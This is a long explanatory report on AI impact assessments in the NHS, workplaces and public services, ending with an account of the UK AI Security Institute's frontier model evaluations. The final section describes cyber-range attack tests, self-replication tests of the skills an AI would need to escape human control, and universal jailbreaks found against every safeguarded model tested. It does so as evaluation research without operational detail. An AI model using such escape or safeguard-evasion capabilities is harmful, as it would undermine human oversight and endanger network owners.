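Suppose the company that makes the X-ray software has nine employees, is still developing the software, and wants 300,000 chest X-rays from the platform. The company and its answers are invented, but the example follows the institute's steps.

| Step | Who acts | Written record | What can stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reflexive exercise | The company's project team | First version of the AIA template | Only the team itself |
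| 2. Filtering | An administrator and some members of the data access committee | Decision on whether the application goes forward | Missing or careless answers, poor science, or an unacceptable impact |
| 3. Participatory workshop | 8 to 12 panel members, with NHS AI Lab staff | Ranked list of impacts and an independent account of the discussion | Nothing at this stage |
| 4. Synthesis | The project team, then the panel by email | Revised template and the panel's comments | Only the team itself |
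| 5. Data access decision | The full committee | Published decision | Refusal by majority vote |
| 6. Publication | The NHS AI Lab | Finished AIA, with a contact person | Nothing |
| 7. Iteration | The project team, sometimes with the committee | Updated AIA beside the old one | Loss of access to the scans |

The first exercise is "reflexive" because the team examines its own assumptions. The applicants' guide, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), allows two to three hours for a meeting and one to two for writing up the answers. The template has four parts. In the first, the team describes what the project is for, what goes into the system and comes out of it, and who will deal with it. The institute wants groups as specific as nurses, administrators or patients of a particular kind, so "clinicians" would be too vague. The second part covers common ethical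 problems, including discrimination, surveillance, consent, loss of skills among staff, and misuse.

In the third part, the team describes the best and worst cases, considering what could go wrong both if the system fails and if it works as intended. The company might write that, in the best case, a radiologist reads every urgent X-ray within an hour. If the software fails, it could put an X-ray of a collapsed lung at the back of the queue. If it works as intended, radiologists could come to trust the order so much that they leave the last hundred images until morning. The team also lists the conditions for success, which are easy to overlook. Researchers studying an AI tool for diabetic eye disease in Thailand found that it caused delays in hospitals without a stable internet connection or good enough lighting for the photographs.

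In the last part, teams list the possible harms and who would suffer them, and rate how important, urgent, difficult to put right and difficult to detect each harm is. The company might rate the missed lung as important, urgent and hard to detect, since nobody looks at the back of the queue until later. It could then propose that a radiologist glance at every image within four hours. None of the four ratings is a probability, and the institute left out an overall risk level because it wanted teams to think about a wider range of effects. Without these, it is hard to compare a slight harm that is certain with a grave one that is unlikely.

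At the filtering stage, an administrator checks that the application is complete. Committee members without a conflict of interest then judge its scientific quality and whether the team has answered clearly and seriously. Chatbots can now write answers that seem serious within a minute, so this test would probably filter out fewer applications today than in 2022. Another criterion is that the answers "do not identify any unacceptable impacts" that would put patients or clinicians at severe risk. Read literally, this could penalise a team for describing its worst case honestly and let through a team that left out the same harm.

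The NHS AI Lab suggested using this stage to pick out the applications that most needed a workshop. The institute advised against this at first, because the committee would have to guess which projects were risky before hearing from any patients, and would probably favour the risks it already knew about. HUDERIA's usual order has the same weakness.

For the workshops, the Lab would recruit a paid panel of 25 to 30 people, particularly from groups whose views developers seldom hear, and teach them the basics in a two-hour session. Different members would attend each three-hour workshop. The company has 20 minutes to explain its software in plain English and another 20 to answer questions. The panel then spends up to an hour listing possible effects. The developers stay silent during this part unless the facilitator asks them a factual question. The facilitator asks the panel questions such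 as "Who could be harmed if this system fails?" and "Who would benefit most?", and an independent expert, called a "critical friend", helps them explore the answers. Finally, the members group the effects and vote for the most important by sticking dots next to them.

The panel might well notice something the company has missed. In the hospital example, most patients with misplaced X-rays escaped harm because a doctor noticed their symptoms. A panel member who works with migrants could point out that this depends on patients being able to describe their symptoms. Someone who speaks little English or has dementia may get worse in a corridor without anyone realising. Even if the software made mistakes equally often for these patients, they would suffer more of the harm. The company could not discover this by testing the software on more X-rays.

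In the synthesis, the company adds what it has learned to the template. It might promise to work only with hospitals where a radiologist reads the X-rays of such patients within 30 minutes, whatever their place in the queue. The panel has two to four weeks to comment on the plan and can tell the committee whether it finds the system acceptable. The Ada Lovelace Institute admits that this process may not change the design.

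The full committee has at least 11 members: an independent chair and deputy chair, five academics from different fields, two patient representatives and two people from the NHS AI Lab. It reads the AIA alongside the company's data protection assessment and the account by the workshop's rapporteur, who records the discussion for the panel. Its questions include whether it agrees with the company's scenarios, and whether a patient would find the plans to reduce harm reasonable. It also looks for differences between the AIA and the rapporteur's account. If the company has left out the patients with dementia, the committee can send the assessment back or refuse access. Comparing the AIA with the rapporteur's account is probably the best safeguard in the process, because the company writes only the AIA and the panel checks the account.

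The institute is inconsistent about publication. In its main report, it wants the Lab to publish every AIA that has completed the exercise and the workshop. In its guide for applicants, it requires publication only if the committee grants access. Refused applicants may publish their own assessments, and the committee may publish anonymous observations about them. Publishing every AIA would be more useful, since refused assessments would show other developers what the committee considers unacceptable, but the institute was worried that publishing those could create legal liability.

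The company has to revisit its assessment after two years and whenever the project changes significantly, for example if it wants to use the software on children. The committee can make this a condition of keeping access to the X-rays. Withdrawing access is a weaker threat by then, because it does not undo what the software has already learned from them.

### Why someone outside the project must be able to refuse

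The institute takes its idea of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. In his account, an actor (here, the company) is accountable if it has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Without consequences, a team could record a long list of harms and then carry on as planned, which the institute considers one of the main ways an AIA can fail.

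The patients' panel can question the company and judge its plans, but only the committee can impose a consequence. Readers of the published AIA can only criticise it. Patients have a lot of influence over what the committee hears, but little over its decisions because their representatives hold two of the 11 votes. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that this may weaken their ability to pass judgement.

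The committee's power comes from controlling access to scans that developers want. Researchers at Data & Society argued in 2021 that an AIA needs a source of legitimacy, such as a law that requires it. Britain had no such law, so the institute used access to the scans instead. This could work without waiting for Parliament, but it would reach only developers who need those particular scans, and not a company that buys its X-rays from a hospital abroad. The committee also could not stop a hospital from using the finished software.

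The accountability argument is convincing up to a point. If nobody outside the project can refuse it, the assessment depends on the team's goodwill. But an outside committee might never use its power to refuse, especially if its own organisation wants the projects to succeed. Only a record of the committee's decisions could show whether it does.

### Cost, consultation for show and self-assessment

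The Ada Lovelace Institute expects an algorithmic impact assessment to cost more than a data protection assessment, mainly because of the workshops. For a batch of five applications, it estimates £3,000 to recruit 30 participants, £2,000 to £4,000 for administration and £13,800 to £20,700 to pay the participants. This comes to about £3,800 to £5,500 per application, excluding staff, venues and software. The estimate for pay is probably too high, because it assumes that all 30 people attend all five workshops. With 12 at each, pay would be about £6,200 to £9,400. The institute says developers of AI for high-stakes medical decisions should regard such costs as a necessary part of the work.

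That is reasonable for the sums involved, particularly as the NHS would organise the workshops and the company would spend only about ten hours on the whole assessment. The number of workshops is a bigger problem, because the Lab would have to run a hundred a year if a hundred teams applied. The institute suggests holding them in quarterly batches, letting similar projects share one, and eventually using past decisions to choose which applications need one. The last suggestion would bring back the guessing the institute wanted to avoid, though it would be based on more evidence.

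A second objection is that companies could use the panel for show, playing down the concerns it raises, which critics call "participation washing". The institute's main answers are to pay the panel, to have the Lab run the workshops and to require the company to respond before the committee decides. It also says that the organiser should ideally be independent of both the applicants and the NHS, but the Lab is part of the NHS. Worse, the institute would allow a researcher from the applicant company to act as facilitator if that person is impartial. The facilitator decides which questions to pursue and when the developers may speak, so this exception undermines much of the protection, and the Lab could easily rule it out.

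The institute would have liked patients to help design the systems and to meet again before anyone used them, but it judged a second round of meetings to be beyond the project's scope.

The third objection is that the company assesses itself even though it wants the scans. The institute replies that developers learn more if they work through the questions themselves, and that the committee's review makes them answerable to someone else. But the institute recognises that the committee might come under political pressure to approve projects. Such committees mostly deal with privacy, so the members would also have to learn to judge a much wider range of harms.

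### Seven questions for other organisations

Few organisations control data that developers need, so most could not copy the committee's role. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore sets out seven questions for anyone who wants to introduce an AIA. In plainer words, they are:

- How will you manage while the field is immature? Environmental assessment has consultants, standards and regulators, but AIAs had hardly any of these in 2022.
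- What has to happen beforehand? The NHS, for example, would need to document where its images came from, what patients had consented to and which biases it had tested for.
- Who can carry out the assessment? Companies may have to do it themselves for now, but the institute does not want this to become permanent.
- How will affected people take part in a meaningful way? They need pay, the freedom to criticise and a guarantee that the developer will respond.
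- What document will come out of it, and where will you publish it? The NHS template leaves out technical details, partly because companies worried about trade secrets.
- Who decides whether the assessment is good enough and the impacts are acceptable? There was no agreed standard, so the committee would have to build one up from its own decisions.
- How will you pay for trials, evaluate them and improve the method? A trial should find out whether the assessment reduces harm as well as whether teams complete it.

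The last question matters most because the institute had designed a method but not tested it. It acknowledged that the case for AIAs rested mainly on theory and on experience in other fields.

### What became of the trial and the platform

The trial was supposed to supply the missing evidence. According to techUK's *Event round-up* of a talk on 9 February 2022, the plan was for the NHS in England to pilot the method. The Lab later wrote on an undated NHS England web page, *The AI Ethics Initiative*, that the AIA "is being trialled" for access to national collections of medical images, such as the Covid-19 chest imaging database. The trial therefore did not have to wait for the new platform.

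The trial has no known results or completed assessments, and there is no known case of the committee refusing a project or of a developer changing one after talking to patients. It is unclear whether the NHS finished the trial, or how far it got. The University of Edinburgh evaluated the whole Lab in 2024, but its summary, *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab*, mentions neither the AIA nor the platform.

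The platform seems to have remained a plan. Digital Health News (2021) described it as one of the Lab's two major imaging projects, and the institute wrote in 2022 that it did not yet exist as a database. NHS England's *AI Imaging* page, also undated, describes the Lab as still "looking to extend" its Covid-19 collection into the platform. No announcement has turned up that the platform opened or that the NHS cancelled it.

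Money may have played a part. According to Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m*, the government cut the Lab's total budget from a promised £250 million to £139 million. *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England* gives the Lab's dates as 2019 to 2024. The institute had reasonably warned that the committee had no basis in law and would depend on NHS funding, but nothing directly links the cut to the trial's fate.

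In September 2025, NHS England announced a £6 million platform for AI research in screening (Digital Health News, *NHSE to launch £6m AI research screening platform*, 2025). It lets hospitals join trials of AI tools, whereas the Lab's platform would have given developers images for building and testing such tools. There is no indication that the new platform uses the institute's AIA.

In the United States, Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* criticises assessments that rely on self-reported checklists and miss the experiences of the people affected. Data & Society (2026) has since published a toolkit with slides, scripts and consent forms for discussing a system with each group it could affect. The main session is a short presentation and an hour's discussion, so it is much easier to organise than the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshop. An organisation that uses the toolkit still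 has to decide who can stop the project if the discussion goes badly.

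## Assessing AI at work and in public services

The NHS planned to use its control of the scans developers needed to make them assess their systems. Employers have data about their staff and seldom need anyone's permission to manage them with software, so the two methods for workplaces and public services rely on persuasion. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) wrote the *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2023) for employers, with a grant from the data protection regulator. The Alan Turing Institute wrote the stakeholder impact assessment for civil servants. It began as part of the government's 2019 guidance on AI ethics and safety, which the Turing has since expanded into eight workbooks. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) gives the current version.

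### Ten standards of good work

IFOW's method covers software that makes or informs decisions about who gets work and on what terms, including pay, promotion, discipline and task allocation. IFOW's *AI at work* advises employers to look beyond legal compliance and consider whether such software promotes good work. It defines this as work with dignity, autonomy, equality, fair pay and conditions, a sense of community, and support for people to develop their talents. IFOW's Good Work Charter turns this idea into ten standards.

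In an invented example, a warehouse employs 240 pickers, who collect items from the shelves. Supervisors write the rota two weeks ahead, and pickers swap shifts among themselves. Each picker spends about 45 minutes of an eight-hour shift waiting for orders. A supplier offers software that forecasts orders, assigns shifts three days ahead and cuts the waiting to 15 minutes. The software gives the most popular shifts to the fastest third of the pickers.

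| Standard | What the shift software could do |
|---|---|
| Access | People who need to arrange childcare in advance may have to turn the job down |
| Fair pay | The warehouse needs fewer paid hours, so pickers earn less |
| Fair conditions | Pickers learn their shifts three days ahead instead of two weeks |
| Equality | Older and disabled pickers may get more of the unpopular shifts |
| Dignity | One number, items per hour, decides how the firm treats a person |
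| Autonomy | Pickers can no longer swap shifts |
| Wellbeing | Pickers lose half an hour of rest in each shift |
| Support | Pickers on changing shifts find it harder to meet their union representative |
| Participation | The supplier sets the rules without asking the pickers |
| Learning | Training lowers a picker's items per hour, so people avoid it |

The effect on pay is easy to miss because the hourly rate stays the same. If pickers collect 100 items an hour when they are not waiting, each will collect 775 items a shift instead of 725. The warehouse can then handle the same orders with about 6.5% fewer paid hours. A picker who used to work 36 hours a week at £13 an hour loses about £30 a week.

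### The Good Work assessment, step by step

IFOW's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a case study on the government's website, describes a process in which the employer first questions the supplier, or records its own choices if it builds the software itself. The employer also needs a technical audit clear enough for workers to scrutinise. In a warehouse, for example, a union representative who reads that the software ranks people by items per hour could point out that this penalises anyone working in the aisle with the heavy goods.

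IFOW acknowledges that employers can only learn what suppliers are willing to disclose, though it hopes that careful customers will lead suppliers to be more open. It also acknowledges that it does not specify how to choose a good auditor, which is a serious gap because a warehouse manager is unlikely to be able to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

The employer then uses this information to decide whether a full assessment would be proportionate. Here it clearly would be, because the software affects the hours and income of 240 people. But an employer who sees the software as just a calendar could stop at this point, before the pickers have had much chance to object.

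In a full assessment, the employer documents how it involves the workforce, which risks it expects, how it will reduce them and how it will monitor the system. Workers and their representatives should take part throughout. The pickers might explain that they use the waiting time to rest their backs, and that parents rely on shift swaps during the school holidays. The employer could respond by turning the lost half hour into a paid break, allowing swaps and rotating the popular shifts.

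Once the software is in use, IFOW encourages the employer to set up and pay for a permanent workplace forum. Its members would include legally accountable managers and representatives of the workers who use the system or took part in the assessment. The forum would monitor the system and give workers a place to challenge it. In the warehouse, it could compare injuries, refused swaps and items per shift with what the employer predicted. IFOW does not describe the forum as having the power to switch the software off.

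Unions can make up for some of this weakness. In June 2024 IFOW published two further guides under the method's abbreviation, GWAIA. Thomas's *GWAIA* (2024) sets out the legal basis for the process and how to use it in collective bargaining. IFOW's *GWAIA* (2024), a guide for workplace representatives, is meant to equip union representatives to carry out the process. A union that negotiates over shifts can make its agreement depend on changes to the software. But most private-sector workers in Britain do not belong to a union, and for them the result depends mainly on the employer.

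### The Turing's stakeholder impact assessment

The Turing organises its questions around four values, which Smidak lists in *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* as Respect, Connect, Care and Protect. Roughly, they mean respecting people's dignity, dealing with others openly and inclusively, caring for everyone's wellbeing, and protecting justice and the public interest. The Turing calls them the SUM Values because they are meant to support, underwrite and motivate responsible work with data. Leslie and colleagues treat them as a starting point for discussion and do not claim they cover every moral concern.

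A project team carries out the assessment at three stages. Suppose a council wants software to rank reports about children who may be at risk, so that social workers read the most urgent first.

At the design stage, the team first considers whether AI is the right solution, given the council's existing procedures, data, staff and money, users' needs, and the complexity of the problem and its setting. HUDERIA's zero questions are similar, but a team following its usual order reaches them only after analysing the risks. The Turing's order is better, because a team will find it harder to abandon a system after working on it for weeks. The team also considers whether the businesses in the supply chain respect human rights.

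Next, the team examines what the software will predict, which statisticians call the target variable. This is probably the most useful part of the design stage. The council wants to find children who are being neglected, but its records may only show which children went into care. Software trained on those records would learn to predict social workers' past decisions, and it could do that very accurately while still being bad at finding neglect. For example, if social workers were quicker to remove children from poor families, the software would move reports about poor families up the queue.

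At the development stage, after training and testing the model, the team checks whether its first assessment still holds. If the software works badly for babies, for example, the team has to reconsider a plan that assumed the software could rank children of any age. The team must also set a date for reassessment.

At the deployment stage, the team compares its predictions with what has happened and looks for effects it did not foresee. It might find that social workers no longer read the reports at the bottom of the list. Every reassessment includes a plan for the next one. Leslie and colleagues do not set a fixed interval between reassessments, but say it should be proportionate to the scale of the system's potential impact. The team therefore chooses its own deadline based on its estimate of the impact, which may well be too low.

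The team also chooses how to involve stakeholders at each stage. Leslie and colleagues want a more representative range of people to take part as the project develops, but suggest discussing possible harms with them only "when appropriate". The council could therefore leave parents out of a discussion about software that ranks their families. IFOW's method gives the people affected a more secure role, but covers them only as workers.

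### What data protection and equality assessments miss

Leslie and colleagues say that data protection and equality assessments go "only part of the way" towards identifying the effects of an AI project. In the warehouse, for example, a data protection assessment would look at the records of each picker's speed. The employer might satisfy that assessment by telling staff what data it collects, limiting access and deleting old records. A private warehouse does not have to carry out an equality impact assessment. If it did one anyway, the assessment would mainly compare groups, and would show no difference if men and women of all ages each had to collect 50 more items a shift.

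Greater work intensity can still do harm. *The New Frontier*, a 2021 report by a parliamentary group, links pronounced harm to workers' mental and physical wellbeing with constant monitoring and target-setting technology. The link does not prove that the technology causes the harm, because employers who constantly monitor their staff may also treat them badly in other ways.

People can also lose discretion in their work. According to *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025), management by algorithm reduces employees' autonomy and centralises decisions. A warehouse supervisor who used to give a lighter shift to someone with a bad back might no longer be able to. An experienced social worker might have to deal with families in the order the software sets, despite knowing that one of them is in trouble.

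Other effects are visible only across the workforce as a whole. Suppose every picker works 10% faster to get a better shift. The software still gives the popular shifts to only a third of them, so everyone works harder and the pickers as a group gain nothing. Each ranking may be accurate, and no picker can point to a wrong decision.

Queen Mary University of London's *Report of the Launch of the AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) records a speaker's view that public bodies mostly consider equality as part of their data protection assessments. The speaker warned that any change to the duty to assess data protection would therefore affect equality too.

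### The employers' objection

Employers can reasonably object that they already have to do much of this, with health and safety law as their best argument. British employers must assess risks to workers' health, including stress, and consult workers about them. If the pickers injure their backs because they have lost half an hour of rest, a competent safety assessment should have anticipated it. IFOW's method therefore adds less on work intensity than a comparison with data protection suggests. But a safety assessment would not normally cover the lost £30 a week, or the end of shift swaps unless it made people ill.

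The Turing deals with the overlap by fitting its assessment in with the compulsory ones. Employers using IFOW's method could likewise reuse the descriptions of the system and its data from their data protection assessment, which would leave more time for talking to workers.

The time an assessment takes is a bigger problem for small firms. A company with eight employees can hardly spare a manager for a long series of meetings about a rota. IFOW's proportionality check helps, because a firm can skip the full assessment when little is at stake. IFOW also argues that good jobs benefit the employer, since poor ones are associated with more absence, ill health and staff turnover.

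This second argument is weaker. The warehouse would save about £375,000 a year in wages, which the pickers would lose. To give up that saving willingly, the employer would have to expect to save at least as much from lower absence and turnover. The Good Work assessment can prevent harms the employer never intended, such as trouble over school holidays, but it is less likely to prevent a loss of wages that is the employer's reason for buying the software.

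### The unions' proposal for compulsory assessments

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, wants to make assessments compulsory. In April 2024 it published a draft law written by two barristers, Allen and Masters. The *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* would require employers to complete a Workplace AI Risk Assessment before using AI to make or support "high-risk" decisions, which are those that could affect someone's legal rights or have a similarly significant effect.

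The employer would describe the system, its purpose, its logic, its data and how it was made. It would then assess the risks to workers' rights under health and safety, human rights, equality and data protection law, and list measures to eliminate those risks. At least a month before using the system, it would have to share the assessment with workers, listen to their concerns and discuss how to remove or change anything harmful. It would also have to consult unions.

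The employer would repeat the assessment at least every 12 months, whereas the Turing lets the team set the interval. Later assessments would also have to report how often people had changed the system's decisions on review and whether the system had caused harm in the workplace. This information would help workers check the employer's original predictions. If the warehouse had promised that supervisors would correct unfair shifts, but supervisors had changed only three in a year, the pickers would have good reason to doubt the promise.

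Workers could complain to an employment tribunal, where the employer would have to prove that it had complied. The tribunal could award compensation and recommend changes, and an employer that ignored the recommendations would have to pay more. Allen and Masters left blank the maximum award for a missing or inadequate assessment, so it is hard to say how much this would deter a large company.

The TUC's assessment would be harder to avoid than IFOW's but would cover less. If the pickers have no legal right to more than their contracted hours, losing £30 a week might not count as a risk to their rights. The same goes for shift swaps. The pickers could still raise these issues in the consultation, because the draft recognises all "legitimate concerns and interests", including wellbeing and human contact with the employer. The employer would have to listen but could still go ahead.

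The draft would let the government exempt microbusinesses or reduce their duties. A full exemption would leave some workers unprotected from software that larger employers have to assess. It would be better for the supplier to prepare the technical part of the assessment once for all its customers, so that a small firm would only have to discuss the effects with its own staff.

The TUC cites a survey in which 69% of working adults in the UK agreed that employers should have to consult staff before introducing technology such as AI. But according to Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like*, the draft did not have government backing in 2024, and there is no sign that it has gained any since. The Welsh Government's *Managing technology that manages people* (2024) addresses some of the same issues for the Welsh public sector. It gives guidance on how employers and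 workers can deal with such systems together, including steps to complete before introducing a system and requirements to meet afterwards.

### Trials and uptake

IFOW has been testing its method in a sandbox for employers. Its *Further information and FAQ* asks each employer to assess at least one use of AI, appoint a senior manager to lead the work and attend six workshops over 12 months. IFOW is particularly interested in high-risk uses, such as language models in hiring and software that monitors workers' emotional states. It tells employers that the Council of Europe's AI treaty will require the UK to ensure that many workplace risks are assessed in advance, but the UK's signature alone does not create that duty.

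*IFOW Sandbox* (Gilbert, Marriott and Leslie, April 2026) describes how the programme recruited, selected and studied firms in its first year. It is not known how many employers have completed an assessment, or whether any has changed or dropped a system as a result. Participants can remain anonymous in IFOW's reports, which probably encourages frankness but makes the results harder to check. IFOW also accepts donations from participating companies. It asks donors to agree to be listed as participants on its website, but not every listed company has necessarily donated.

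The Alan Turing Institute has produced material for or with at least two government departments. *Process Based Governance in Action* (2024) adapts the institute's wider approach to AI ethics for the Department for Business and Trade. The Ministry of Justice helped to test the workbook on impact assessment. In June 2025 the government published the institute's *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet* (2025), which came out of long collaboration with ministry staff. The institute has also published an online module on stakeholder impact assessment.

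Local government may find the method harder to adopt. Queen Mary University of London reports that one speaker at the launch of the workbooks described gaps in skills, uneven readiness and a culture that avoids risk. There are no known figures for how many public bodies have completed a stakeholder impact assessment, and no known case of an assessment stopping a project.

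## Testing what frontier models can do

The methods for hospitals, workplaces and councils start from a particular use, such as sorting X-rays or planning shifts. Nobody can list all the uses of a frontier model in advance, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) relies mainly on capability evaluations of the model itself. According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, an early statement of its plans, the institute tests new models before and after their release. In its first year, AISI chose models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones.

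### The kinds of test

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) distinguishes six kinds of test. Each leaves something open even if the model does very well.

| Kind of test | What happens | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated question set | The model answers hundreds of questions and software marks the answers | Whether the model can apply its knowledge in a longer task |
| Long-form task | The model writes something complex, such as instructions for a laboratory procedure, and graders score it | Whether a person could follow the instructions |
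| Agent task | The model works by itself, with software tools, in a simulated setting | Whether it would succeed in a real one |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists try to make the model or its safeguards fail | Whether people with less skill could do the same |
| Human uplift study | Some people do a task with the model, others with the tools they already have | Whether these people resemble the ones who would do harm |
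| Human-impact study | Researchers measure how using a model affects people | Whether the effect lasts outside the study |

Uplift studies come closest to measuring how much a model adds to the danger. A model that explains something anyone can find in a library may get full marks on a question set but provide no uplift. However, uplift studies need new volunteers each time, while software can run the same 280 questions on every new model overnight. This is probably why AISI has published many more question-set scores than uplift figures.

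AISI tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and whether they can help with laboratory work in chemistry and biology that could also be used to make a weapon. Its tests of autonomy cover long software tasks and the skills a model would need to escape human control, such as copying itself to another computer. AISI also studies how models influence people, including through persuasion and emotional dependence.

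Safeguard tests apply to all of these. A safeguard is a measure against misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or using a second model to block harmful answers. Researchers use capability evaluations to find out what a model could do without safeguards, and safeguard tests to find out how hard the safeguards are to get round.

### One evaluation from threat to report

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and with what resources. For example, a criminal might already have access to one computer on a company's network and want to control the rest. This usually takes skilled people days. AISI wants to know whether an AI model could do it for the criminal.

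The next step is to design a task that fits the threat. AISI's early cyber tests were mostly puzzles in which the model exploits a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that such puzzles are too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and poorly represent defenders' monitoring. The institute therefore started building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with many connected machines. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

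Testers then have to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A language model only produces text, so they add a scaffold, meaning software that lets the model run programs, see the results and plan its next step. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, using separate practice tasks to avoid tailoring it to the test. The model's success rate rose by almost 10 percentage points. The best scaffold also needed only about 13% as much computing to reach a success rate of 25%. An attacker could make similar improvements, so a test with a poor scaffold would be falsely reassuring. AISI may also run models with their safeguards disabled, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

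In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The same result can look quite different depending on the statistic. Mythos Preview solved the range in 30% of its attempts, but also at least once in ten attempts. *Pass@k*, a common measure, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who can try three times has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of at least one success is more relevant if failure has no consequences, but on a real network a failed attempt might alert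 the defenders.

Pass rates are the main statistics AISI reports from its pre-release tests, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. They show whether a model succeeded but not how, and a software bug can distort them. Testers therefore also study transcripts of what the model did.

Finally, AISI shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries' governments, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Companies use the findings to strengthen safeguards and make release decisions. After testing Mythos, AISI also told the public that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, and urged organisations to improve their basic security.

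Outsiders can check only part of this work. In its trends report, AISI does not name the models behind most of its results, and it keeps details of the most dangerous tasks secret to prevent misuse. The secrecy is justified, but it means readers have to trust AISI's judgement about how well each task represents the threat.

### Results up to the end of 2025

The trends report covers two years of tests and is a useful baseline for later ones. In late 2023, models completed less than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models completed 50% on average. That year, AISI also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience.

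Models made similar progress at working autonomously. On software tasks that would take a person more than an hour, their success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to 42% in mid-2025. On 11 tests of the skills a model would need to replicate itself, the best model of early 2023 scored less than 5%, while two models scored over 60% by summer 2025. These tests are simplified, and copying itself in the real world would require a model to perform many such actions in sequence without anyone noticing.

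In biology, people with PhDs scored 38% on AISI's open-ended questions, and the best models scored up to about 61%, which AISI reports as a 60% increase relative to the experts' score. AISI also rated models' laboratory instructions on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential part is missing. Models first produced feasible instructions in late 2024, and researchers confirmed some of them in a laboratory.

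The report also describes an uplift study, in which AISI asked people without relevant expertise to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions of those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The figure of 4.7 is a ratio of odds, not of the number of people who succeeded. If 20 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 1.175, which means about 54 of 100 succeed with a model. If only 2 of 100 succeed with the internet alone, the same ratio gives about 9 of 100 with a model. AISI does not give these percentages, so it is hard to tell how many more people could do the task with a model.

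Writing laboratory instructions is easier than carrying them out. AISI found in internal studies that novices with access to a model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The model may well have helped, but the comparison between heavy and light users is weak evidence of this, because more determined people probably ask more questions and take more care in the laboratory.

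Safeguards improved, though very unevenly. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, meaning an attack that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. An expert needed ten minutes to find one that worked for requests about biological misuse in one model, and over seven hours in another model released six months later. The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

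That claim overstates the evidence, which compares two models in one of the best-defended domains. AISI found that another model's safeguards held out for five hours against attempts to get biological help, but for only ten minutes against a different kind of request. It also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. The strength of safeguards seems to depend mainly on how much work the developer puts into them.

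### The tests of 2026

By early 2026, models were getting too good for some of the older tests. To measure progress across models, AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a cyber time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

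In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The time horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded both trends.

It is uncertain how much better the models are. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so AISI could not tell from the test where either model would start to fail. AISI had also timed human experts on only a little over a third of all its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Still, METR, an American research non-profit, found a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, so the fast growth is unlikely to be a quirk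 of AISI's test.

Models also soon completed the cyber ranges. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, and was the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between six successes and three could easily be luck, but even one success shows that a model can do the task.

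AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger defences and no deliberate way in, whereas the earlier ranges contained weaknesses for models to find. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, helped review its design. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards disabled.

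| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models developed and tested their own ideas about how to get in, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

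*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats about how Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-defended real network. The range's computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. One security feature was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use.

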